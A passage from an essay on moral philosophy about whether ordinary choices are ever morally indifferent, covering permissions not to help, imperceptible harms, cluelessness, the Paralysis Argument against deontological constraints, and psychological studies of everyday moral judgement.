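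Noggle's view makes many actions optional again, but hardly any morally indifferent. If helping others is one of a person's central projects, it bears on how they pursue all their other projects, including which hotel they book. Noggle quotes the Kant scholar Thomas Hill, who describes others' happiness as an "always potentially relevant moral consideration". The person may often decide in favour of the hotel, but the choice is never morally indifferent.

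### Free to refuse, but not to help badly

In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), the philosopher Theron Pummer thinks that the sacrifice involved in helping and the value of running one's own life can make it permissible not to help. But he argues that when someone does help, it is often wrong to help less if helping more would require no greater sacrifice.

Suppose the shopper is permitted to keep $50 because they have already given a lot, but they decide to give it away. One charity would use it to save the sight of 25 people, and another would save the sight of one. On Pummer's view, it may be permissible to keep the money but wrong to give it to the less effective charity. The shopper could refuse to give because they would lose $50, but once they have decided to give the money away, that reason can't justify leaving 24 more people to go blind.

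The result is still odd, because the shopper who saves one person's sight acts wrongly, while another who buys wine and saves nobody's does not. Scolding the first shopper would be a bad idea if it would probably make them stop giving. A defender of Pummer's view can accept this, since a wrong act doesn't always deserve harsher criticism than a permissible one. The shopper who gives to the less effective charity has still done something generous, unlike the wine buyer.

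Pummer, in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, extends the permission not to help to cases in which helping would leave you no worse off overall. He holds that you aren't required to choose a career in medicine over one in music, even if medicine would be better both for others and for you. He appeals to autonomy, and sketches a view on which people may choose between options that have different valuable features. Douglas Portmore's test, which forbids an act if some alternative ranks higher both morally and overall, seems to make the career in music wrong. Pummer's verdict is closer to what most people believe. It also implies that the size of the sacrifice, which both Scheffler and Cullity rely on, isn't the only thing that can make refusing to help permissible.

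Even with the permissions Pummer allows, giving to medicine is still morally better than giving to music in this example. His theory assesses where a gift goes as well as whether to give, so it applies duty to a choice that many people regard as entirely their own business. A donor who thinks that any gift is a bonus, and so beyond criticism, confuses being free not to give with being free to give in any way.

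### How generous people can raise the standard

Accounts that limit the duty to help usually exempt sacrifices that would be unreasonable to demand. Carbonell (2012) argues in *The Ratcheting-Up Effect* that this limit can move, because people who sacrifice far more than most provide evidence about how much a person can bear.

One of Carbonell's examples is Paul Farmer, a doctor who founded an organisation that runs clinics for some of the world's poorest people. In its early years he split his time between a hut in Haiti and the basement of his Boston office. Another is Susan Tom, a single mother in California who adopted over a dozen children with illnesses or disabilities. Both seem to think they should be doing more, although most onlookers would say they have gone well beyond their duty.

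Carbonell thinks obligations depend on what people can reasonably demand of one another, and that they can't reasonably demand a sacrifice that a person would be justified in believing too great. Until they hear of Tom, someone might be justified in believing that nobody could raise so many sick children without becoming depressed or emotionally deadened. Learning otherwise doesn't mean they must adopt a dozen children, since Tom's sacrifices may still be more than anyone owes. But smaller commitments involve smaller sacrifices, and someone who gives $100 a year may no longer have a good excuse for not giving $1,000.

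One could object that ignorance only excuses people and never changes what they ought to do. Carbonell replies that parents in 1650 had no obligation to avoid smoking near their children, because nobody could have known it was harmful. Even if the objection is right, people could still be blamed for more after learning about people like Tom.

Carbonell measures sacrifice by what people actually lose, not by how burdened they feel, and grants that Farmer and Tom lose a great deal. Their lives show that people can bear such losses, which is a good answer to someone who thought they couldn't cope with giving more. The argument is weaker against someone who knew they could cope but thought it too much to ask.

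If Carbonell is right, a person may again have a duty to give in response to some of the 400 letters that a cap lets them refuse. Giving was already better than not giving, so it was never morally indifferent. A choice is entirely free of the duty to help only if both options leave just as much for other people, like the choice between beer and wine at the same price.

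## Effects too small to notice or too remote to foresee

A shopper choosing between beer and wine at the same price will have the same amount left to give away either way, but the two purchases have different effects. Each adds to some producer's sales, and the few seconds spent crossing to another shelf may hold up another customer. If every effect counts, the choice still matters morally. Many people would reply that such effects are too small to count, or that nobody could predict them. Both replies are weaker than they seem, and deontologists need the second more than consequentialists do.

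### Harms that nobody can perceive

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each eating one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. By the following week they have begun to doubt whether this was right, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts, as a fraction of the harm that many such acts do together, so each bandit has still taken the equivalent of one lunch, a hundredth from each of a hundred people.

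Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a similar case with a thousand torturers. Each used to turn up the current on one victim in a thousand small steps. Now each presses a button that turns up the current on all thousand victims by one step, which is too small to feel. The victims still end the day in the same agony. Parfit offers two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. Pain may get worse by an amount that the sufferer can't detect, or an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If the second explanation is right, the shopper's drive is morally significant as one of the millions that pollute a city's air, even if the air would be no worse without it.

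In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan argues that a series of acts cannot cause great pain unless at least one of them makes a noticeable difference. He imagines a victim whose pain increases as a dial is turned, and who is asked after each turn how it feels. The victim says "fine" at the start and "agony" at the end, so some turn must change the answer and therefore make a noticeable difference. Critics, including Julia Nefsky, doubt this because "agony" may be vague, with no exact point at which it begins. In the same way, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something less than a heap, yet if you keep removing grains the heap eventually disappears.

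### One chicken and a crate of twenty-five

If Kagan is right, every case of this kind is a triggering case, in which most acts make no difference and a few make a large one. He thinks buying meat works this way. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate each time it has sold that many. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, and one triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know which customer they are has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to live and die on a farm, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken raised and killed.

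Suppose that eating the chicken gives the shopper 1 unit more pleasure than any other dinner would, and that a farmed chicken suffers 5 units of harm. The purchase always does 1 unit of good, and once in 25 times it also does 125 units of harm. Its expected value is 1 − 125/25 = −4, the same as if the farm killed one chicken to order for each customer. So an act-consequentialist can't excuse the purchase because it will probably change nothing.

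The main objection, which Mark Budolfson has pressed, is that real supply chains have slack. Shops expect sales to vary, and they throw away what they don't sell. Suppose a supermarket sells about 10,400 chickens a month, with a standard deviation of 100, and would cut its regular order by 1,000 only if sales fell below 10,000. One purchase then affects the order only if sales would otherwise be 9,999. If monthly sales follow a bell curve, the chance of this is roughly 1 in 750,000, so the expected effect of a purchase is about 1/750 of a chicken. The expected harm is then far less than the shopper's 1 unit of pleasure, which reverses the verdict.

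The objection works only if the shopper knows that the shop is nowhere near a threshold. If sales might be anywhere between two thresholds 1,000 sales apart, the chance of triggering a change is 1 in 1,000 and the expected effect is again one chicken. Prices complicate this, because when one person stops buying chicken, it becomes very slightly cheaper and someone else may buy more. How much a purchase matters therefore depends on how the particular market works. Kagan's argument does show that we can't settle the question just by saying that a purchase probably makes no difference.

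A deontologist may find the purchase significant even if its expected effect is close to zero. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who have written a book on complicity, hold that people are complicit if they knowingly make a causal contribution to someone else's wrongdoing. A person can contribute without making a difference. If a motion needs three votes and four people vote for it, it would have passed without any one of them, yet all four helped to pass it. Similarly, a customer of a vineyard that cheats its pickers helps to pay for the cheating even if the vineyard would never miss the sale. The contribution is tiny, so the moral reason against it is probably weak, but a calculation of expected effects leaves that reason out.

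### How a drive to the shop changes who is born

Some small acts have enormous effects that nobody can trace. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019; final version 2021) gives the example of driving to the supermarket for milk. The drive slows some people's journeys and speeds up others', and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a shift of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. The drive is then part of the cause of everything that child does, including the changes that the child's own movements make to other conceptions.

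In a footnote, they estimate how many people a drive has to affect before it has probably altered a conception. Assuming that a person has one child on average, they put the threshold at 700,000 days of people's lives. This is far too high, because a life of eighty years contains about 29,200 days, so 700,000 days would include about 24 conceptions on their assumption. An act is more likely than not to alter at least one conception once it affects a little over 20,000 days. Eighty years is about 700,000 hours, so they may have counted hours and written days.

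Correcting the error strengthens their argument. A drive that changes the timing of 1,000 people's day, with no further effect on them, has about a 3 per cent chance of altering a conception. If their timetables stay slightly different for three weeks, the chance rises above 50 per cent.

The effects on later generations include deaths. According to MacAskill and Mogensen, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal accident. Once a drive has replaced a few hundred future motorists with different ones, it has very probably led to a road death that would not otherwise have happened. It has very probably prevented one too, because the motorists who were never born would have had accidents of their own.

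### Lenman's charge of cluelessness

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that unforeseeable consequences are fatal to consequentialism. Acts that influence who is born have what MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* call "massive and inscrutable causal ramification", so the consequences people can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. If total consequences determine whether an act is right, Lenman concluded, nobody has any idea which acts are right.

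G. E. Moore, who accepted that we never have reason to think a particular act is our duty, hoped that an act's effects fade as they spread. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart later compared these effects to ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this hope in *Cluelessness* (2016). In her example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people and so changes which children they conceive. The difference in value between one child's whole life and another's is far greater than the value of a safe crossing, and the number of altered lives grows with each generation.

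The good and bad effects also can't be expected to cancel out. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. The average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps it is about 8 steps, and after a million about 800. If helping the old lady is worth one step, the remote effects will almost certainly outweigh it, for better or worse. So Greaves concedes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping her will turn out better than walking on.

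Her reply appeals to what we can reasonably expect. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and we have no reason to think either act more likely to do so. Such possibilities change the expected value of both acts equally, so they do not affect the comparison. The remaining difference is the old lady's safe crossing, so a consequentialist who judges by expected value should help her.

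Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should treat two possibilities as equally likely when their evidence favours neither. The principle leads to contradictions if people apply it without restriction. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour, you could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of one half, or list every colour and give red a much smaller probability. Greaves answers that people can usually see which division is natural, and that the old lady's case has no such puzzle. It would be unreasonable to be 90 per cent sure that helping her, rather than walking on, would lead to the tyrant, because there is no reason to think so.

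Greaves thinks a different kind of cluelessness is a real problem. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population will make later people better off and that it will make them worse off. These arguments aren't symmetrical, as the two tyrants are, so we can't simply cancel them out. This makes some charitable gifts very hard to assess, but it doesn't affect the choice between beer and wine.

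Other consequentialists answer Lenman differently. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which gives people reason to follow them even though they don't know all the consequences of single acts. A short online reply that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that something can matter even if we can't reliably keep track of it. For example, remote deaths would still be bad if nobody could ever trace them.

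### The Paralysis Argument

Lenman thought that the problem belonged to consequentialists, because other theories let people attend to local concerns and treat one another decently. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that it is worse for anyone who believes in constraints on doing harm. They ask whether such a person should shake a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice, the Dice of Fortuna. The person knows that the faces are numbered, but not how many faces there are, and gets a dollar for shaking the box. If the total rolled is below average, a life is saved. If it isn't, somebody dies.

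Most believers in constraints would refuse to roll dice that might either save a life or kill someone, since the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. But a drive to the supermarket to buy milk also kills some people and saves others, in numbers nobody can predict. So if it is wrong to roll the dice, it seems wrong to make the drive too.

The full argument relies on two asymmetries that explain many constraints. The first is between doing harm and allowing it, so the reason not to kill someone is stronger than the reason not to let someone die. The second is between harming and benefiting, and a case from Philippa Foot shows why a believer in constraints needs it too. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, but someone who can't get out of the way in time is blocking the only road. Driving on would kill one person but actively save five. To explain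 why the driver must stop, a believer in constraints has to hold that the reason not to kill is stronger than the reason to save, not just stronger than the reason not to let people die.

There is no matching asymmetry between giving a benefit and allowing one. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug and could use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. You should obviously let them use it to save the five. If saving people yourself carried as much extra weight as killing them yourself does, it might be right to keep the vial and save the one.

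The table applies these claims to one remote death that either option is as likely to cause as to prevent. Its invented weights count doing harm ten times as much as allowing harm or giving a benefit of the same size.

| What may happen (chance of each: one half) | If you drive | If you sit still |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies early | −10 (you caused it) | −1 (you allowed it) |
| Somebody escapes an early death | +1 (you caused it) | +1 (you allowed it) |
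| Expected weight | −4.5 | 0 |

If the milk is worth 2, the value of driving rises to −2.5, which still makes it the worse option. Over generations, the remote deaths grow to hundreds or thousands, while the value of the milk stays the same. Even saving a child's life isn't enough to make acting the better option, because the rescuer helps cause everything the child and the child's descendants do.

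So a believer in constraints should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with *sallekhana*, the ideal death in Jain ethics, in which a person sits motionless and starves to avoid harming any living thing. Retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah wouldn't help, because buying it, stocking it and driving there would all affect the world. They consider the conclusion absurd and infer that one of the assumptions behind it must be rejected.

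### Six objections and their answers

MacAskill and Mogensen consider six ways of avoiding the conclusion. Lenman's own remedy is to ignore consequences that no conscientious person could foresee. If every consequence that is less than certain counts as unforeseeable, people may run any risk they like. Setting a fixed probability threshold is no better. Suppose that pressing a button brings you a small benefit and has a chance of killing one person that falls just below the threshold. Before pressing it, you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. Surely you should reconsider. How much a risk counts must depend on the size of the harm as well as its probability, and both are already factors in the Paralysis Argument.

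Perhaps people aren't responsible for harm that comes about through other people's free choices, as most remote harm does. MacAskill and Mogensen challenge this with the case of an arms dealer whose customer, a dictator, will use the weapons on civilians. If the dealer refuses, a competitor will make the sale. Most people think the dealer should refuse anyway. The natural explanation is that selling the weapons would be a way of doing harm, even though the dictator's soldiers would do the shooting.

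The philosopher Fiona Woollard holds that a person does harm only if an unbroken sequence of substantial facts links their behaviour to it. An absence usually breaks the sequence, and a chain of events lasting centuries will probably have at least one link that fails her test. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a magician's box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. If you press a button on top, the machinery runs and someone in the front row dies. Nobody knows what happens inside, but anyone who presses the button has killed that person.

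The fourth objection is that the drive is fair to everybody. Each future person is as likely to gain from it as to lose, and the driver gets some milk, so nobody could reasonably have complained beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an example from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance would give everyone in the town a better chance of survival, but most people think it would be wrong to buy it.

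Parfit's work on identity suggests another limit. On a common account, an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it, so an act cannot harm anyone who would not have existed without it. Eventually everyone alive will owe their existence to the drive. MacAskill and Mogensen expect this to take hundreds or thousands of years, and until then the drive can kill people who would have existed anyway. They also point out that many deontologists reject this account of harm.

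The last objection is that sitting still is also a way of doing harm. Jonathan Bennett gives the example of someone whom an earthquake throws on top of another person, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. Staying there looks like killing. On Bennett's theory, you make something happen when most of the other ways you could have moved would not have led to it. Nearly all the other ways that someone who stays at home for ever could have moved would have led to a different future. If Bennett's theory is right, they therefore make the resulting future happen just as much as a driver does.

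MacAskill and Mogensen answer that stillness may be necessary for the exact future that follows without being necessary for any particular death in it. They also cite a familiar counterexample to Bennett, in which Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room while dust settles on a circuit and sets off a bomb that kills Bill. It sounds wrong to say that Henry killed Bill. But they admit that they aren't sure what makes the earthquake case different, or that the argument really recommends immobility. This seems the least secure of their six answers. Even if it fails, believers in constraints may still face severe demands. If every option does harm, they might have to choose the one that does least, which could be just as demanding as staying still.

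### Escaping paralysis by working for posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different solution. A constraint on doing harm usually gives way if enough good is at stake. Getting milk doesn't do enough good, but reducing the risk of human extinction might. They quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting this risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A person who works to prevent engineered pandemics would therefore be allowed to act despite the harmful side effects.

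On this view, though, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", and no other acts would be allowed. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that consequentialism has the same implication. Deontologists who take this way out can no longer object that consequentialism demands too much, and so lose one of the main attractions of limiting the duty to help. This does not trouble MacAskill and Mogensen, who never thought the objection was strong.

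Even if we accept its assumptions, the escape is uncertain. A longer human future contains more murders and car crashes as well as more happy lives, and the person who made it possible helped to cause them all. With the weights in the table, the added future would have to contain more than ten times as much benefit as harm. Optimists may believe that it will. But someone who believes in constraints, and whose view already implies that buying milk is too dangerous, could reasonably hesitate to prolong history by a million years.

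### Replies from defenders of constraints

The most developed reply comes from Charlotte Unruh, who first set it out in her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020). She thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss harms as too remote to count. Someone who knows that an unknown chemical will eventually turn poisonous has a strong reason not to pour it into a well, even though nobody can say who will drink the water or when. Her solution is that the drive doesn't put anyone in more danger than they were in already.

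In one of Unruh's examples, Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, from which it will probably fall. In another, a rock is already there and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will fall at a different moment and may hit a different car, so Ann may cause a death in either case. But swapping the rocks leaves every driver in the same danger as before. Unruh thinks that driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks, because for any person living two hundred years from now, the drive is as likely to prevent their early death as to cause it.

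In a 2023 article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh argues that when an act doesn't raise anybody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the table, this replaces −10 with −1. Driving and sitting still then both come to 0, so the milk is the deciding factor.

Kamm's ambulance seems to count against this, because it lowers everyone's risk of dying. Unruh replies that the constraint applies to each kind of harm separately, and that compensating people for a harm doesn't undo it. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over and less likely to die of their injuries, so it does increase one risk. If a town instead buys an ordinary ambulance, which will cause some accidents, but also trains its drivers so well that the number of accidents doesn't rise, nobody is more likely to be run over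 and the purchase is permissible.

This answer depends on saying when two harms are of the same kind, which may be difficult. Suppose also that, in the Dice of Fortuna, a curse already threatens one random person and shaking the box only changes who that person is. On Unruh's view you may then shake it for a dollar, which sounds callous, although leaving the box alone would protect nobody. The original example seems worse because we naturally picture the victim as someone who was safe until you picked up the box.

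Unruh thinks we should care about the remote effects of our acts. She suggests that knowing how far these effects reach should encourage us to build institutions that reduce future harm. But she regards any such obligation as limited, so deontologists can still say that consequentialism is too demanding.

Richard Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology*, reports David O'Brien's suggestion that deontologists use the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm a person intends, or uses as a means, is harder to justify than harm they merely foresee. The shopper intends no remote deaths and doesn't need them in order to buy milk, so a constraint on intended harm wouldn't forbid the drive. But it wouldn't forbid running over the person on the road to the beach either, because that death is also a side effect. Chappell notes that Howard Nye, who published an argument similar to the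 Paralysis Argument in 2014, also criticises this response.

Chappell suspects that belief in constraints mostly reflects how vivid a harm is. A victim we can see or touch seems to matter far more than an unknown person in a later century. He argues that if vividness isn't a good reason to count one death for more than another, constraints on nearby harms may be no better founded than constraints on remote ones. Unruh's reply partly answers this. The person on the road was safe until the rescuer drove towards them, whereas no one's trip to buy milk made the person in a later century less safe. That difference in what happens to the victims would remain even if we could see them all equally clearly.

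All these arguments compare an act's consequences with those of an alternative that nobody performed. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that to speak of the consequences of an unperformed act is to assume that there is a fact about exactly how history would then have gone. He finds this assumption highly dubious and thinks the problem extends beyond consequentialism. If he is right, it may make no sense to say that a certain crash in 2200 would not have happened if the shopper had stayed at home. It could still make sense to say that an act raises or lowers the chance of a crash, which is all that Greaves and Unruh need.

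### How far a constraint reaches

For a consequentialist, a death caused and a death prevented have equal weight, so unforeseeable effects cancel out. They don't cancel under a prohibition on causing death, which gives more weight to a death caused than to one prevented. Taken literally, the prohibition therefore counts against every act that might change who is conceived, including many that a consequentialist would regard as trivial. A short list of prohibitions can permit ordinary daily acts only if it includes a further condition, such as Unruh's requirement that a prohibited act must increase somebody's risk.

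Even with that condition, a constraint applies to much ordinary behaviour. The figures above imply that about one American motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal accident. Over some 50,000 drives in a lifetime, that is a risk of about one in five million per drive. The risk is tiny, but the driver imposes it on other people. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that theories which give some reasons infinite weight cannot easily accommodate risks like this. If any chance of killing counts, nobody may ever drive, but if only certainty counts, the prohibition hardly ever applies. A cut-off between the two leads to paradoxes, because two acts may each fall below it but together exceed it.

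Deontologists can avoid this by giving the reason against killing great but finite weight, and allowing people to impose small risks. Drawing on Woollard, Unruh argues that people's bodies and belongings would hardly be their own if they could never cook, drive or play sports without making sure that nobody could be hurt. She thinks that this permits the ordinary risks of driving, but not dropping stones from a balcony for fun, since people lose very little by giving that up. On this account, there is a moral reason against every trip to the shop, but people are still permitted to go.

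## How people separate moral from non-moral actions in daily life

Most people would be surprised to hear that there is a moral reason not to drive to a shop. Those who think morality has a limited scope treat such reactions as evidence that much of life falls outside it. Their opponents also appeal to ordinary judgement, since people who learn that a brand of chocolate depends on child labour usually agree that buying it mattered morally. Psychologists have measured some of these judgements, though seldom with this dispute in mind.

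### Children on rules and harm

In the 1970s the American psychologist Elliot Turiel tested whether young children treat all rules alike, as his teacher Lawrence Kohlberg believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his method. An experimenter tells a child about a misdeed, such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school allowed it, or if it happened in another country. Turiel classed a judgement as moral if the child thought the act wrong whatever the local rules were, and as conventional if the child thought it wrong only because of those rules.

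Most children distinguished moral from non-moral actions by age four. The education website MoralEdK12 quotes a four-year-old who had just seen one child hit another. She said hitting hard would be wrong even without a rule against it, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry".

Nucci and Turiel (1976), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, tested whether children distinguish moral from conventional misdeeds by sending pairs of researchers into ten preschools to observe real incidents. One researcher recorded each incident while the other interviewed a child who had seen it. A judge who didn't know the hypothesis then classified the incidents as moral or conventional, and agreed with the child in 43 of 46 cases. Nucci and Turiel (1978), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, reported 83 per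 cent agreement between children and researchers.

These experiments show that small children recognise two kinds of wrongdoing, but not what they think about acts that break no rule, such as choosing juice over milk. Nucci and Weber (1995), in *Social Interactions in the Home and the Development of Young Children's Conceptions*, came closer to that question by interviewing 20 middle-class children aged three and four, along with their mothers. The children separated personal matters from both moral and conventional ones, and the mothers thought it important to leave personal matters to the child. So the idea that some choices are a person's own business appears early, at least in families that encourage it. But the interviews don't show that children place these choices beyond moral assessment, since a choice can be a person's own business because it is morally permissible.

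Turiel's own later work makes it harder for a deontologist to use his results to show that morality is naturally limited to harm, justice and rights, as he believed. In 1991, he and his colleagues found that many American students thought incest was wrong everywhere, whatever the law said, but did not mention harm when they explained why. By his test that is a moral judgement, yet the researchers reserved the word "moral" for standard cases of harm and unfairness. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues have since found that people judge some acts in the same way while saying that the acts harm nobody. They asked about acts such as eating a pet dog killed by a car and cleaning a toilet with the national flag. According to the encyclopedia, it is still an open question whether Turiel's definition holds across cultures. *Morality, convention and conventional morality* argues that moral philosophers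 should not rely on his view to separate moral rules from other social norms.

### How often adults report a moral event

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, been the target of, seen or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They could also answer "none of the above". They reported such an act in 28.9 per cent of responses, or about three or four of the twelve hours between nine in the morning and nine at night.

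UMass Amherst's *Mohammad Atari discusses how often conversations about morality occur in everyday life* summarises findings by the psychologist and his colleagues, who used a different measure. They asked people how much of their conversation touched on morality, then examined what other people actually said. A phone app recorded short snippets of 542 Americans' days, and trained assistants read the transcripts for moral content. The researchers also trained a computer model to look for moral content in Facebook posts.

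| What the researchers counted | Amount of data | Share with moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Phone reports about the past hour (Hofmann) | 13,240 reports | 28.9% |
| People's estimates of their own conversations (Atari) | 581 people | 21.5% |
| Recorded snippets of talk (Atari) | 50,961 snippets | 4.7% |
| Private Facebook posts (Atari) | 111,886 posts | 2.2% |

People seem to overestimate how much they talk about morality, but part of the gap comes from counting conversations rather than snippets. If one conversation in five touches on morality for a quarter of its length, about 5 per cent of snippets will have moral content, so 20 per cent and 5 per cent could both be right. This can't explain the whole gap, because people who were asked how much of their talk was *about* morality still said 17.9 per cent on average. But their estimates can't be very accurate. The averages for the fifteen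 topics on the list, which included food, work and fashion, add up to more than 150 per cent, and the topics probably don't overlap that much.

Neither study measures how many acts people regard as morally indifferent. Suppose the shopper walks past the collection box, gets a signal on their phone twenty minutes later, and answers "none of the above". They may think walking past was permissible, or that it had nothing to do with morality, or they may not have noticed the box. The question is about "moral" and "immoral" acts, which most people would take to mean good and bad ones, so someone who thinks every act is subject to moral assessment and most are merely permissible would also answer "none of the above" for a permissible act. Silence in the recordings is no better evidence of indifference, since people may think about moral issues without discussing them, as Atari points out. If Scheffler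 is right, morality can also apply to what people do when they aren't thinking about it.

The high figure gives the wide view little support either. It includes acts that people only saw or heard about, and an hour with one reported moral event also contains dozens of unreported acts. Repeated signals may also have led people to look for moral events, or to give the researchers the answers they seemed to want. A defender of the wide view could welcome the first effect, because it would mean that people find more moral significance in their day when they pay attention.

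About half of the reports concerned care or harm. Another 3.8 per cent concerned self-discipline or the lack of it, so a few people count conduct that mainly affects themselves as morally significant.

Small matters can also raise moral questions. Nautilus' *Maybe I Am the Asshole* describes an internet forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, as one woman did after confronting her brother for proposing marriage at her graduation dinner. Researchers analysed 369,161 posts from such a forum and concluded that many moral experiences psychologists have barely studied are common in everyday life, according to an abstract quoted in *Uniquely positioned to shed light everyday moral dilemmas* (2024). But everyone who posts there already suspects they may have done wrong, so the posts can't show how often people see a moral question in their day.

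### Which norms people call moral

In *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether people in their country should follow a given norm, and then whether that answer was a moral judgement or some other kind. They used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group the norms that participants had rated similarly.

The first study surveyed 690 philosophers and 199 other Americans. Both groups separated norms about unjustified harm and freedom from norms about prudence, authority and ways of life, such as wearing sunscreen, standing up for a judge or not eating raw oysters in summer. The oyster example is about as close as the study comes to a shopper's choice of drink, and even the philosophers tended to call such judgements non-moral. But a philosopher who calls advice about oysters prudential may still think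 it wrong to serve a guest a bad oyster.

The main study compared about 50 people from each of five groups on 50 norms, including ten from each of four religions. Secular participants counted eight norms as moral, including returning a lost wallet and not killing people for no reason. Jewish participants counted the same eight and treated most of their own religious norms as a separate, non-moral group. Mormons added seven norms of their own. Muslims counted seven of the eight, along with nine of the ten Muslim norms, which ranged from praying five times a day to serving the eldest guest first. The Hindu participants' answers showed no clear division between moral and non-moral norms. A second round with new participants gave the same main results.

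The samples were small, and the groups differed in more than religion. Only 36 per cent of the Hindu participants in the first round were native English speakers, against more than 90 per cent of the Jewish, Mormon and secular participants, so the groups may have understood the word "moral" differently. In every group, people were also more inclined to call a norm moral the more strongly they felt about it. Still, the results count against the claim that people everywhere draw the same boundary. Many Muslims and Mormons, for example, would not accept that the shopper's choice between beer and wine is morally trivial, because their religions forbid alcohol, and an argument that assumes it is obviously trivial will not persuade them.

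Hofmann and colleagues found that religious and non-religious people reported good deeds about equally often, and that religious people reported fewer immoral events, mainly because they heard about fewer. Religious people therefore didn't report more moral events overall, even though some of them may count more norms as moral. But the study didn't separate one religion from another, and Levine and colleagues found that religions differ.

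### Failing to help, and shopping

The philosophical dispute is partly about failures to help, such as walking past a collection box. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students*, gave 605 students aged 11 to 17 a questionnaire about 27 situations, nine of which involved not helping someone in need. The students judged whether each act was wrong and, separately, whether the person had a right to do it. In most of the nine situations, a majority thought it was wrong not to help, yet most students also thought a person had the right not to. By contrast, nearly all of them said a person had no right to keep money that a stranger had dropped.

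Saying that someone has a right to do what is wrong need not be contradictory. The students may have meant that nobody should force a person to help, as Nozick thought about most of ethics beyond respect for rights. Or they may have used "wrong" loosely, for conduct that is worse than it could be. The questionnaire didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell which they meant. Ye and colleagues suggest that most Chinese people see helping as a kindness, and that reports of extortion schemes have made many wary of it. The students came from one city school and one rural school, and more than half of the oldest city students thought it acceptable not to help. So the study is weak evidence about people in general, but it counts against the idea that ordinary opinion places refusing to help outside morality.

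Adults also distinguish what is good from what is owed. In two experiments with 1,310 people in all, McManus, Mason and Young (2021) found that participants judged people more obligated to help a sibling than a cousin, and a cousin than a stranger. Once the person had helped, though, participants thought better of someone who had helped a stranger than of someone who had helped a relative. Loustau, McManus and colleagues (2023) suggest that people may see helping a stranger as supererogatory, meaning morally good but optional. When the helper could help only one of the two, however, participants thought less of people who chose the stranger over a family member, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes a 'Good Samaritan' Good?* Ross would expect this, since he thought that particular relationships create duties of their own.

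Whether people think they must give to distant strangers is harder to learn from surveys. In Bauer (2025), *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)*, two students, Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel, report a survey that asked 630 people to imagine a child who would die without a new kidney. Some could save the child by donating a kidney, and others by giving up a third of their income for two years. Fewer said they would help if the child lived in a far-away country. The survey also asked whether a person in that situation *should* help, but Göbbels and Hinkel report only what people said they would do. Both sacrifices are far greater than getting one's clothes muddy, as in Singer's example, so someone could refuse them and still accept his weaker principle.

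Research on shopping has mostly looked at purchases with an obvious moral side. *Empathy and moral judgment as psychological mechanisms of socially oriented consumption* (2026) found that moral judgement was associated with socially responsible buying more strongly than any other factor in its statistical model (β = 0.38, where 0 would mean no association). So some people do consider morality when they shop. But this is a correlation, and it concerns choices that already raise a social issue, so it doesn't show what people think about picking up a bottle that, as far as they know, harms nobody.

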